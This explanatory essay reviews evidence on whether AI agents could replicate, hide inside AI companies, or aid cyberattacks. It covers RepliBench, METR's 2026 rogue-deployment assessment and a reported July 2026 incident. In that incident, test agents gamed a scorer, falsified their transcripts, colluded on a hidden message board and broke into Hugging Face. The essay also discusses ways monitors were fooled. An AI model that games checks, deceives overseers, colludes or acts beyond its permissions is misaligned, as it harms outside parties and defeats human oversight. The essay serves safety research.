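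So Wijk and Ngo could both be right, because copies that survived attempts to shut them down would still have to compete in order to matter. Segerie cared about survival because he expected natural selection to favor copies that were better at hiding and spreading. He put a 60% chance on a gradual, irreversible loss of control if AIs became fully able to adapt. Épiphanie Gédéon, who was working with Segerie on the subject, worried that copies might lie dormant on private computers while nobody had much reason to look for them. Gédéon was unsure whether they would ever become more dangerous, but thought that identity checks by companies that rent out computers would slow the first steps a lot.

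Ngo's limit also depends on AI companies continuing to advance, because a rogue AI falls behind only while they do. A pause in AI development, which many people would want if misalignment turned out to be a serious problem, might let it catch up. Ngo answered that a world able to pause its AI companies could also throttle rogue agents. Greenblatt thought this was about 60% likely, which was not enough to feel comfortable, and guessed that quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

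People also might not try very hard to shut down a rogue AI. One commenter on Segerie's post put the chance of a very cautious response, in which humanity hunts down every autonomous AI, at about 60%. The commenter knew of no law against an autonomous AI existing, and thought the public might not mind AIs that behaved like small businesses. Shutdown limits a rogue AI only to the extent that people put resources into shutting it down, and they would have less reason to do so if the AI did little visible harm.

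### Testing the parts

According to Ngo, ARA began as a benchmark that was easy to measure and roughly tracked more serious dangers, and people later began treating it as a threat in itself. Greenblatt considered the benchmark more informative, arguing that an AI that can't survive on its own is unlikely to pose most of the more direct dangers. Wijk at first went further and wrote that an AI's clear lack of the security skills to avoid an easy shutdown would be a fairly strong argument that it could not pose a threat. After Greenblatt pointed out that such an AI could still misuse the access its developer gave it, Wijk limited the claim to AIs operating independently.

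The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, turned the benchmark into 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five leading models. Its paper, *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), divides the problem into four parts: obtaining resources such as money, getting hold of model weights, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time.

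The models could rent servers, write self-replicating programs, and extract model weights protected by simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when tested on the hardest versions. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving fast.

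They were right about the pace. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though the institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Those tests took place more than a year ago, so they probably understate what models can do now.

A real attempt has to get through every necessary stage, and an average score can hide a stage that the model always fails, so a 60% score does not mean that an AI would escape and survive 60% of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in a newsletter an experiment in which an agent found weaknesses in its surroundings about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time, and then copied itself about 88% of the time with the help of ready-made tools. It completed the whole sequence in about 37%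 of attempts. The researchers had built the setting and some of the tools, and the sequence did not include staying hidden for months afterwards.

Scoring a model on its best of ten attempts can also overstate what it could do, because outside a test a failed attempt may alert someone. But the separate tasks can understate what an AI could do, because a model that fails an identity check might find a person to pass it or a service that doesn't require one. RepliBench is good evidence of which steps were hard in early 2025, but not of a limit on replication as a whole.

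### Agents with no weights to move

An AI could avoid several of the hard steps by leaving the weights where they are. An agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, consists of a few text files that set out its personality, instructions and memory. For its thinking, it calls a company's language model over the internet. In *Personality self-replicators* (2026), a writer who uses the name eggsyntax argues that such an agent could spread by copying its files to another server and starting a new instance there. RepliBench had included this possibility the year before, as eggsyntax later acknowledged.

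The files that define the agent take up about 50 kilobytes. Even with a history and a to-do list, they would probably be less than a millionth the size of a model's weights and take about a second to upload, so a limit on outgoing data would not hinder the upload. The agent doesn't need to obtain advanced chips either, because the model's owner provides them. Eggsyntax considered the technical steps well within the abilities of models available in March 2026, and noted that some hosting is free.

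Money would still matter in the long run. People were already trying out agents that supported themselves through prediction markets, odd jobs and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many failed and some succeeded, though eggsyntax found it very hard to tell the successes from the hype. According to the post, agents should compete well because they can work for much less than a human. That may be true against humans, but it doesn't address the objection that companies running the same models would drive the price down.

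Such an agent can move easily because it relies on other people's services, but each of them can cut it off. A hosting company can close its server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and a bank can block its payments. Defenders may also find security flaws in the software that runs it. These defences all have gaps, since an agent might change providers, use cryptocurrency or move to a system that no single company controls. Eggsyntax thought that shutting down such an agent could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, and compared the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which waste a lot of money and time but do not threaten civilisation. In 2021 police forces from eight countries acted together against the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

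The post gave no probability of serious harm. In the discussion, eggsyntax wrote that their estimate of how soon the threat might arrive had changed quickly over the previous month, and that they now put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by humans. Their main reason was a bottleneck at the model providers. As far as eggsyntax knew, models with public weights were still bad at long tasks, so a capable agent had to rely on one of a few companies, any of which could block it.

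That bottleneck is strong, but it lasts only while models with public weights can't do the work. Once they can, an agent can run one itself and no provider can refuse it. Eggsyntax expected misaligned agents to prefer this where they could, because it would make them much harder to shut down. They would then need their own chips again, and the money to pay for them.

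## Staying hidden inside an AI company: METR's 2026 assessment and the attack on Hugging Face

An AI that stays inside the company that built it avoids most of the obstacles a rogue copy would face outside. The company already runs it and pays for the chips, so it doesn't need to copy its weights or earn an income. But it has to keep staff from noticing its unauthorised work, or from stopping it once they notice.

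METR tried to judge how hard that would have been in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents working on its own without any human's approval or knowledge. All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning, and they shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR published its conclusions in May, and they apply to the period from 16 February to 16 March.

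### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could carry out, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a serious lack of any one would prevent it.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

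The evidence about motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

To study opportunity, METR had one of its researchers, David Rein, spend three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned AI. Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but could plan in private. Monitors able to read Rein's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor could read it, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to do what Rein had done. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that Rein also found the models comically bad at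 key parts of the process.

### Robustness as the bottleneck

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR later clarified that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

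On this account, robustness was the bottleneck. Better programming skills would have made little difference to an agent that could already start a small deployment, because someone would probably have found and stopped it before it grew. The limit on outgoing bandwidth similarly gives staff time to respond. Engineers can measure bandwidth, but METR had to judge how well a particular generation of models could deceive people who were looking for them.

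That generation was soon out of date. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months" and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It presented the bottleneck as temporary, which makes its finding more careful than many claims about AI's limits.

The companies had some influence over what METR could publish. They could not veto the report, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without a public announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It still stood by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

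### The attack on Hugging Face

Four months after METR's assessment period ended, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because they would have concealed what the models could do.

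ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

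| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents using an internal service as a message board. Staff let the test continue. |
| 5–6 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the service. They take it offline and add protections. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | Agents obtain working Hugging Face credentials. |
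| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test from running. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

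The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, and turned to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so simply submitting the flags would have worked on the first evening.

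In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more to the agents, because many of them were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to escape from OpenAI or survive beyond the test.

OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four of its private code repositories and reached some of its internal data. They got from one of those units to high-level control of several computer clusters in less than 13 hours. No human operator directed them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale to the public.

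### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had been close to noticing for weeks. Agents began leaving one another notes during training in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The June alert led staff to similar activity, but the person on call advised that they did not need to stop the test. After the second alert, the company took the affected service offline and changed its protections, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

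Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the investigators do not know why. By then the attack had produced little that would help anyone fool the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The alert on 19 July was about different activity, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation. OpenAI then disabled the message board, removed accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the systems they had compromised. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found and shut down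 one more version on 29 July.

### What surprised the investigators

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that she had been wrong about five things. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent launching some helpers, not 1,200 agents. She had assumed that press reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled, but found several working message boards. She had also expected the agents to be stealing answers.

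Cotra's fourth surprise was how much the agents did for one another. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not use any information from the scorer's response, but some agents arranged for the others to receive it. Others risked wrecking their own tasks to test an idea for the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

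The agents also organised the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. Agents agreed on signals for claiming a task, pausing it or vetoing a risky plan. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but their reasoning shows they were generally inclined to help their peers.

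The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. In her interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra explains that recruiters usually approached agents that had little of their budget left. Many of these agents also expected to fail because they had already seen a flag that they thought would count against them in scoring. One agent that still had a large budget agreed to an experiment after reasoning that its chances of success were already near zero. The agent that had thought of one such series of experiments backed out when its own turn came.

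The last surprise was how much effort agents put into falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained some false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, and saw no agent succeed in erasing its history. The agents always said they meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but the false entries appeared in transcripts that the investigators were reading. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, so the two accounts may concern different records.

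### Six days at OpenAI

Cotra and her colleagues learned about the false entries on the second-to-last day of their work. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The first set of about 285 transcripts turned out to be incomplete. If OpenAI had not invited them back and shared a much larger set, they would have published a rather different account.

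OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the messages during training in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or the origin of the behaviour in training. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters a great deal for any estimate of what a misaligned AI could achieve.

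Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The main counts rest on large sets of messages and transcripts and are probably about right. I trust the individual stories less, because the same model selected and summarised them and may have made the agents look more impressive, or less deceptive, than they were.

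OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

### Did METR's finding hold up?

The attack does not strictly contradict METR's finding about robustness, which covered the models that companies had in February and March. The July agents were newer, and they were not trying to persist. They wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing and left a large amount of evidence. Once OpenAI made shutting them down a high priority, it largely succeeded within days.

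The incident may not have been a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, although it did not know what they were doing. The agents' judgement was also about as poor as METR's tests had suggested. They had a working cheat on the first evening but spent five days solving a problem that did not exist.

But the incident showed a weakness in treating robustness as the bottleneck. METR had asked whether agents could withstand an active investigation, and for most of July nobody was conducting one that would have found them. The new message board existed for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a separate case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its behaviour three minutes later. Agents don't need to hide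 well if nobody is looking for them, so the quality of a company's monitoring can matter as much as the stealth of its models.

The activity could also outlast the agents. OpenAI removed their first foothold in early July, but it then launched new agents that had learned similar habits in training and soon created another. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same service. Each group could start from what the last had left, so no group had to stay hidden throughout. An assessment based only on how long one deployment could survive would leave out this possibility.

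People may have underestimated the agents' cooperation more than their stealth. An agent that is weak at some part of a task can get help from one that is better at it, and hundreds of agents can try different routes in parallel. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR had already listed collusion between AIs as a risk in May. The investigators had known that collusion was possible, but they had not expected it on this scale so soon, especially since the agents' developer had tried to keep them apart.

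### Cotra's six-month forecast

In late August, Cotra predicted that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within an AI company. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quoted the forecast along with her remark that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing the incident with the publicly known cheating of six months earlier, when typically a single agent edited a test or looked at an answer file.

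Her six-month timeframe applies only to the first step towards a takeover, although some readers took it to cover the whole process. In that step, another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give agents a reason to maintain a hidden deployment, and rapid progress would give them the ability. The hidden agents could then draw in newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. If the company handed over more and more of its work to AI, the agents might eventually control the company and therefore the development of later models.

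One reason for doubt is that OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them off course. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. An automatic reviewer that it offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

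These results suggest that ordinary customers are unlikely to see a repeat. They are less reassuring about use inside AI companies, where researchers often run models without those protections and will keep giving them very hard tasks. The results also concern whether agents would try something similar and whether safeguards would stop them, while Cotra's forecast was about what agents could do. OpenAI says it is adding stronger isolation and monitoring to its research systems, which could make a covert deployment harder to establish even if models keep improving.

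Moody, in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested, more simply, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that messages and deception turned out to be useful for that. The evidence from July fits this explanation well, which weakens the case that agents will soon want to stay hidden for its own sake, though an agent with a long enough task might have a practical reason to hide.

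It is harder to say whether they could. In October, Rein wrote that current AIs still seemed relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, because recent incidents had left so much evidence. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of the scorer. An agent that doesn't try to hide from people will leave evidence however good it is at hiding, so the incidents can't settle this disagreement. METR's earlier tests of stealth are better evidence for Rein's view, but they are months older.

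A month after the forecast, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also thought it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Her six-month figure is therefore an informed judgement about where things were heading, and nobody has a calculation that could confirm it or rule it out.

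### Waiting for a second assessment

Repeating METR's exercise would be the most direct way to check both the May warning and Cotra's forecast. On 5 December 2026, METR's home page showed no second assessment across several companies. Its recent work has dealt with one company at a time. According to its *Updates* page, METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities.

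In November METR published two studies of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Neither study measured whether agents could now hide from an investigation or survive an attempt to shut them down.

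## The expensive stages of a cyberattack: Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

The July agents broke into another organisation's systems without anyone telling them to, but most research on AI and hacking is about people misusing AI. Investigators have analysed many real attacks by people, so the evidence about which parts are hard is much better for cyberattacks than for hidden AI deployments.

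In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind used that evidence to decide what to test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they objected that existing tests measured hacking skills without showing what the scores meant for real attacks. For example, a company can't tell which defences to pay for from a model's high score at taking programs apart. They proposed finding the stages that cost attackers the most and testing whether AI makes those stages cheaper.

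The paper calls an attack stage a "bottleneck" if it presents "significant hurdles for the attacker". An attack can have several such stages, so this definition is looser than that of a binding bottleneck.

### A basket of attacks

The framework has four steps. Economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, and in the first step Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks in the same way. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with Google's data on break-ins. Many of the attempts were mundane, such as asking about published security flaws or trying to make a fraudulent email more persuasive.

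The researchers looked for kinds of attack that were common and damaging and that AI seemed likely to help with. They settled on seven:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's connection to its database
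- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about

In the second step, the researchers use incident records and experts' estimates to work out which stages of these attacks are expensive. In the third, they choose tests aimed at those stages. The tests are meant to show how often the AI succeeds, how long it takes compared with a person, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.

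The fourth step combines the results into a "cost differential score". The more a model could reduce the cost of attacks, the higher its score. The paper gives success rates for the one model it tested and a heat map of possible savings by attack type and stage, but it doesn't give the savings in dollars. The experts' estimates of what attacks cost without AI are more concrete.

### What each stage costs

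The researchers chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet and WannaCry malware, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and several large thefts of personal data. Ten offensive security experts at Google each studied two attacks. For every stage, they estimated the days of work and the direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Seven attacks received two estimates and six received one, which a second expert then reviewed.

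The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malware or other tools | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
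| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the intrusion from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Preparing the tools was the most common bottleneck and made up the largest average share of the cost. The last stage has a higher average cost in dollars, but only because of SolarWinds. Without that attack, its average falls from $525,000 to $16,500. Because a single case can change which stage looks most expensive, the ranking is only a rough guide to what the next attack will cost.

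The 10% threshold is also low. In an attack with seven equally expensive stages, each would take about 14% of the cost, so all seven would count as bottlenecks. Stages passed the threshold 34 times across the thirteen attacks, an average of between two and three per attack. Most of these stages were probably not binding. By the logic of Amdahl's law, almost two thirds of the cost would remain on average even if AI made weaponisation free.

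### Cost instead of a yes-or-no barrier

All thirteen of these attacks have already happened, so asking whether each stage is possible would reveal little. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that stages such as finding a new vulnerability, which can take experts months, have limited complex attacks to groups with plenty of money and skill. They think the main danger from AI is that it could make such stages much cheaper, so that more people can afford them.

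Measuring cost also captures partial help. If a model halves the cost of an attack, a gang with a fixed budget can attack twice as often, even though the model has removed no barrier. Defenders can use the same measure to compare defences by how much cost each one adds, since much of their work is making attacks more expensive.

But the estimates are based on human experts doing the work, and their labour accounts for much of the cost in the survey. A misaligned AI would be short of different resources than a criminal gang, so the stages that are expensive for the gang may not be the ones that would hold the AI back.

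AI labour also costs money. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that older automated hacking tools needed little computing power, while the most capable AI needs a lot. The report predicts that this trend will favour attackers if it continues. Defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for every system they have to protect, but an attacker can concentrate on a few.

### From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro

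To test the bottleneck skills, DeepMind obtained 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests. Pattern Labs had not published them, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. As in ExploitGym, the model had to find a hidden flag, and it could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both of the simplest, which only checked that it could follow instructions, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often got commands slightly wrong or used options that didn't exist, which was especially damaging in long sequences. When a standard approach failed, it tended to keep trying small variations.

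Its success rate was 40% at staying hidden and 30% at developing malware, but only 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting weaknesses. The researchers suspected that it did better at staying hidden because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. The malware result is notable because developing malware belongs to the stage that experts had found most expensive.

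Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) reached the same conclusion about models used "in isolation". They also warned that most tests neglected how attackers hide and keep their access, where they thought AI could be particularly effective.

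The conclusion was reasonable for early 2025, but the scores behind it were soon out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) focused on the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of those through unintended shortcuts, but DeepMind's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

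Part of the rise from 1 to 11 comes from more generous testing. By November, DeepMind was giving models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models could also search the web, and the software around them prompted them to review their plans. These differences make the two results hard to compare and suggest that the original test may have understated what Gemini 2.0 Flash could do.

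DeepMind had expected the first set of challenges to become too easy for its models, so it and the same supplier developed harder ones. These require the model to carry out a whole attack by researching the target, breaking in, exploring the network and then breaking in again. The new set covers all seven types of attack in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges from start to finish.

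DeepMind therefore decided that Gemini 3 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold but not the level at which the company would expect severe additional harm. The tests were meant to indicate how much money a model would save attackers, but the decision depended heavily on a yes-or-no result. A model that can't finish any attack alone might still make several expensive stages much cheaper for a person who can do the rest.

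The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw similar progress in its own tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do the work of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the model can use during the test. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that their performance kept rising as they used more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. A low score in a test that allows little computing power is therefore weak evidence that a stage is still a bottleneck.

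### Relying on past attacks

The framework assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. Its basket of attacks combines famous ones from before the current generation of AI with those people attempted using chatbots from around 2024. None of the thirteen case studies involved hundreds of AI agents sharing their discoveries, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

Recent evidence partly supports this assumption. Anthropic reported 13,873 observations of malicious activity and could match every one to a category in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods. But the catalogue had no categories for what distinguished the most dangerous attackers, who combined familiar techniques in new ways, such as by letting an AI direct an attack and change plans without human intervention.

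A fixed basket also becomes outdated when attackers change which attacks they use. Inflation statisticians face the same problem, because when the price of one good falls, people buy more of it, and last year's basket no longer matches what they buy. If AI made phishing far cheaper without changing the cost of other attacks, attackers would probably do more phishing, and an average over the old basket would understate how much they had gained.

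The method also assumes that the same stages remain bottlenecks. If AI made weaponisation much easier, tests of weaponisation would show further improvement that hardly mattered, while nobody measured the stage that had become the main bottleneck.

Rodriguez and colleagues expected attackers to adapt and planned to keep updating both the basket and the analysis. This is sensible but takes time, because analysts can only add a new kind of attack after somebody has recorded or imagined it.

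### Nine models of total harm

Even an accurate cost per attack would not tell anyone how much harm to expect, since that also depends on how many people attack and what they damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate all of this for nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks and the disruption of infrastructure. In outline, each of their models calculates

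expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success in turn depends on the steps of the attack, which the models take from MITRE ATT&CK. Because the factors multiply, AI can increase the expected damage through any of them. For example, if it doubled both the number of attackers and their chance of success, the expected damage would quadruple.

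Murray and colleagues first drew on threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Since every answer was a range, they used a computer to repeatedly sample values from the ranges and combine them, producing a spread of possible totals.

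Nine security experts supplied the AI estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where humans and models both estimated the same scenario, their probabilities were mostly similar. But the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers tended to be much lower, and their answers were given with more confidence. The gap in estimated total risk grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

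For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimated effect of AI comes from simulated experts, which were more cautious than real experts in the only direct comparison. The estimates aren't necessarily too low, because the human experts disagreed widely about quantities and may have been wrong.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available at the time increased the expected damage. The estimated damage was significantly higher for an AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more. These results go somewhat further than DeepMind's conclusion in March that AI mainly added speed and scale, because a higher chance of success is also a gain in quality.

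Among the 14 categories of attackers' tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. DeepMind's survey had found that most of the cost usually came earlier, in preparing tools and researching the target. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they are based on different lists of stages and a stage can be expensive without AI helping much with it. But a defender trying to judge where AI would matter most would reach a different conclusion from each.

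Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, which is harder when assessors only call a risk "moderate". Once a model can solve every task in the two benchmarks, the method also can't distinguish it from a stronger model.

### RAND's trial with people

RAND, an American research institute, measured uplift in a randomised trial it ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND gave 157 people, from novices to the technically skilled, a series of hacking challenges that made up three complete attack chains. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

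AI made no statistically significant difference to most of the completion rates. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but the difference in speed was not statistically significant either.

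AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. The models' safeguards slowed people down somewhat. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

The trial is weaker evidence of a barrier than it first appears. Dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI leaves fairly small groups, in which a moderate effect is easy to miss. And when nearly everyone fails to finish a chain, we can't tell from the completion rate whether AI helped with some of its stages. If only one hard stage remained, a small improvement there could suddenly produce many successes. For a similar reason, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies measure "key bottleneck tasks".

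RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a follow-up four weeks later. In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This time the models did the hacking themselves through Claude Code, a program that lets them run commands on a computer. People in the original trial had eight hours. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

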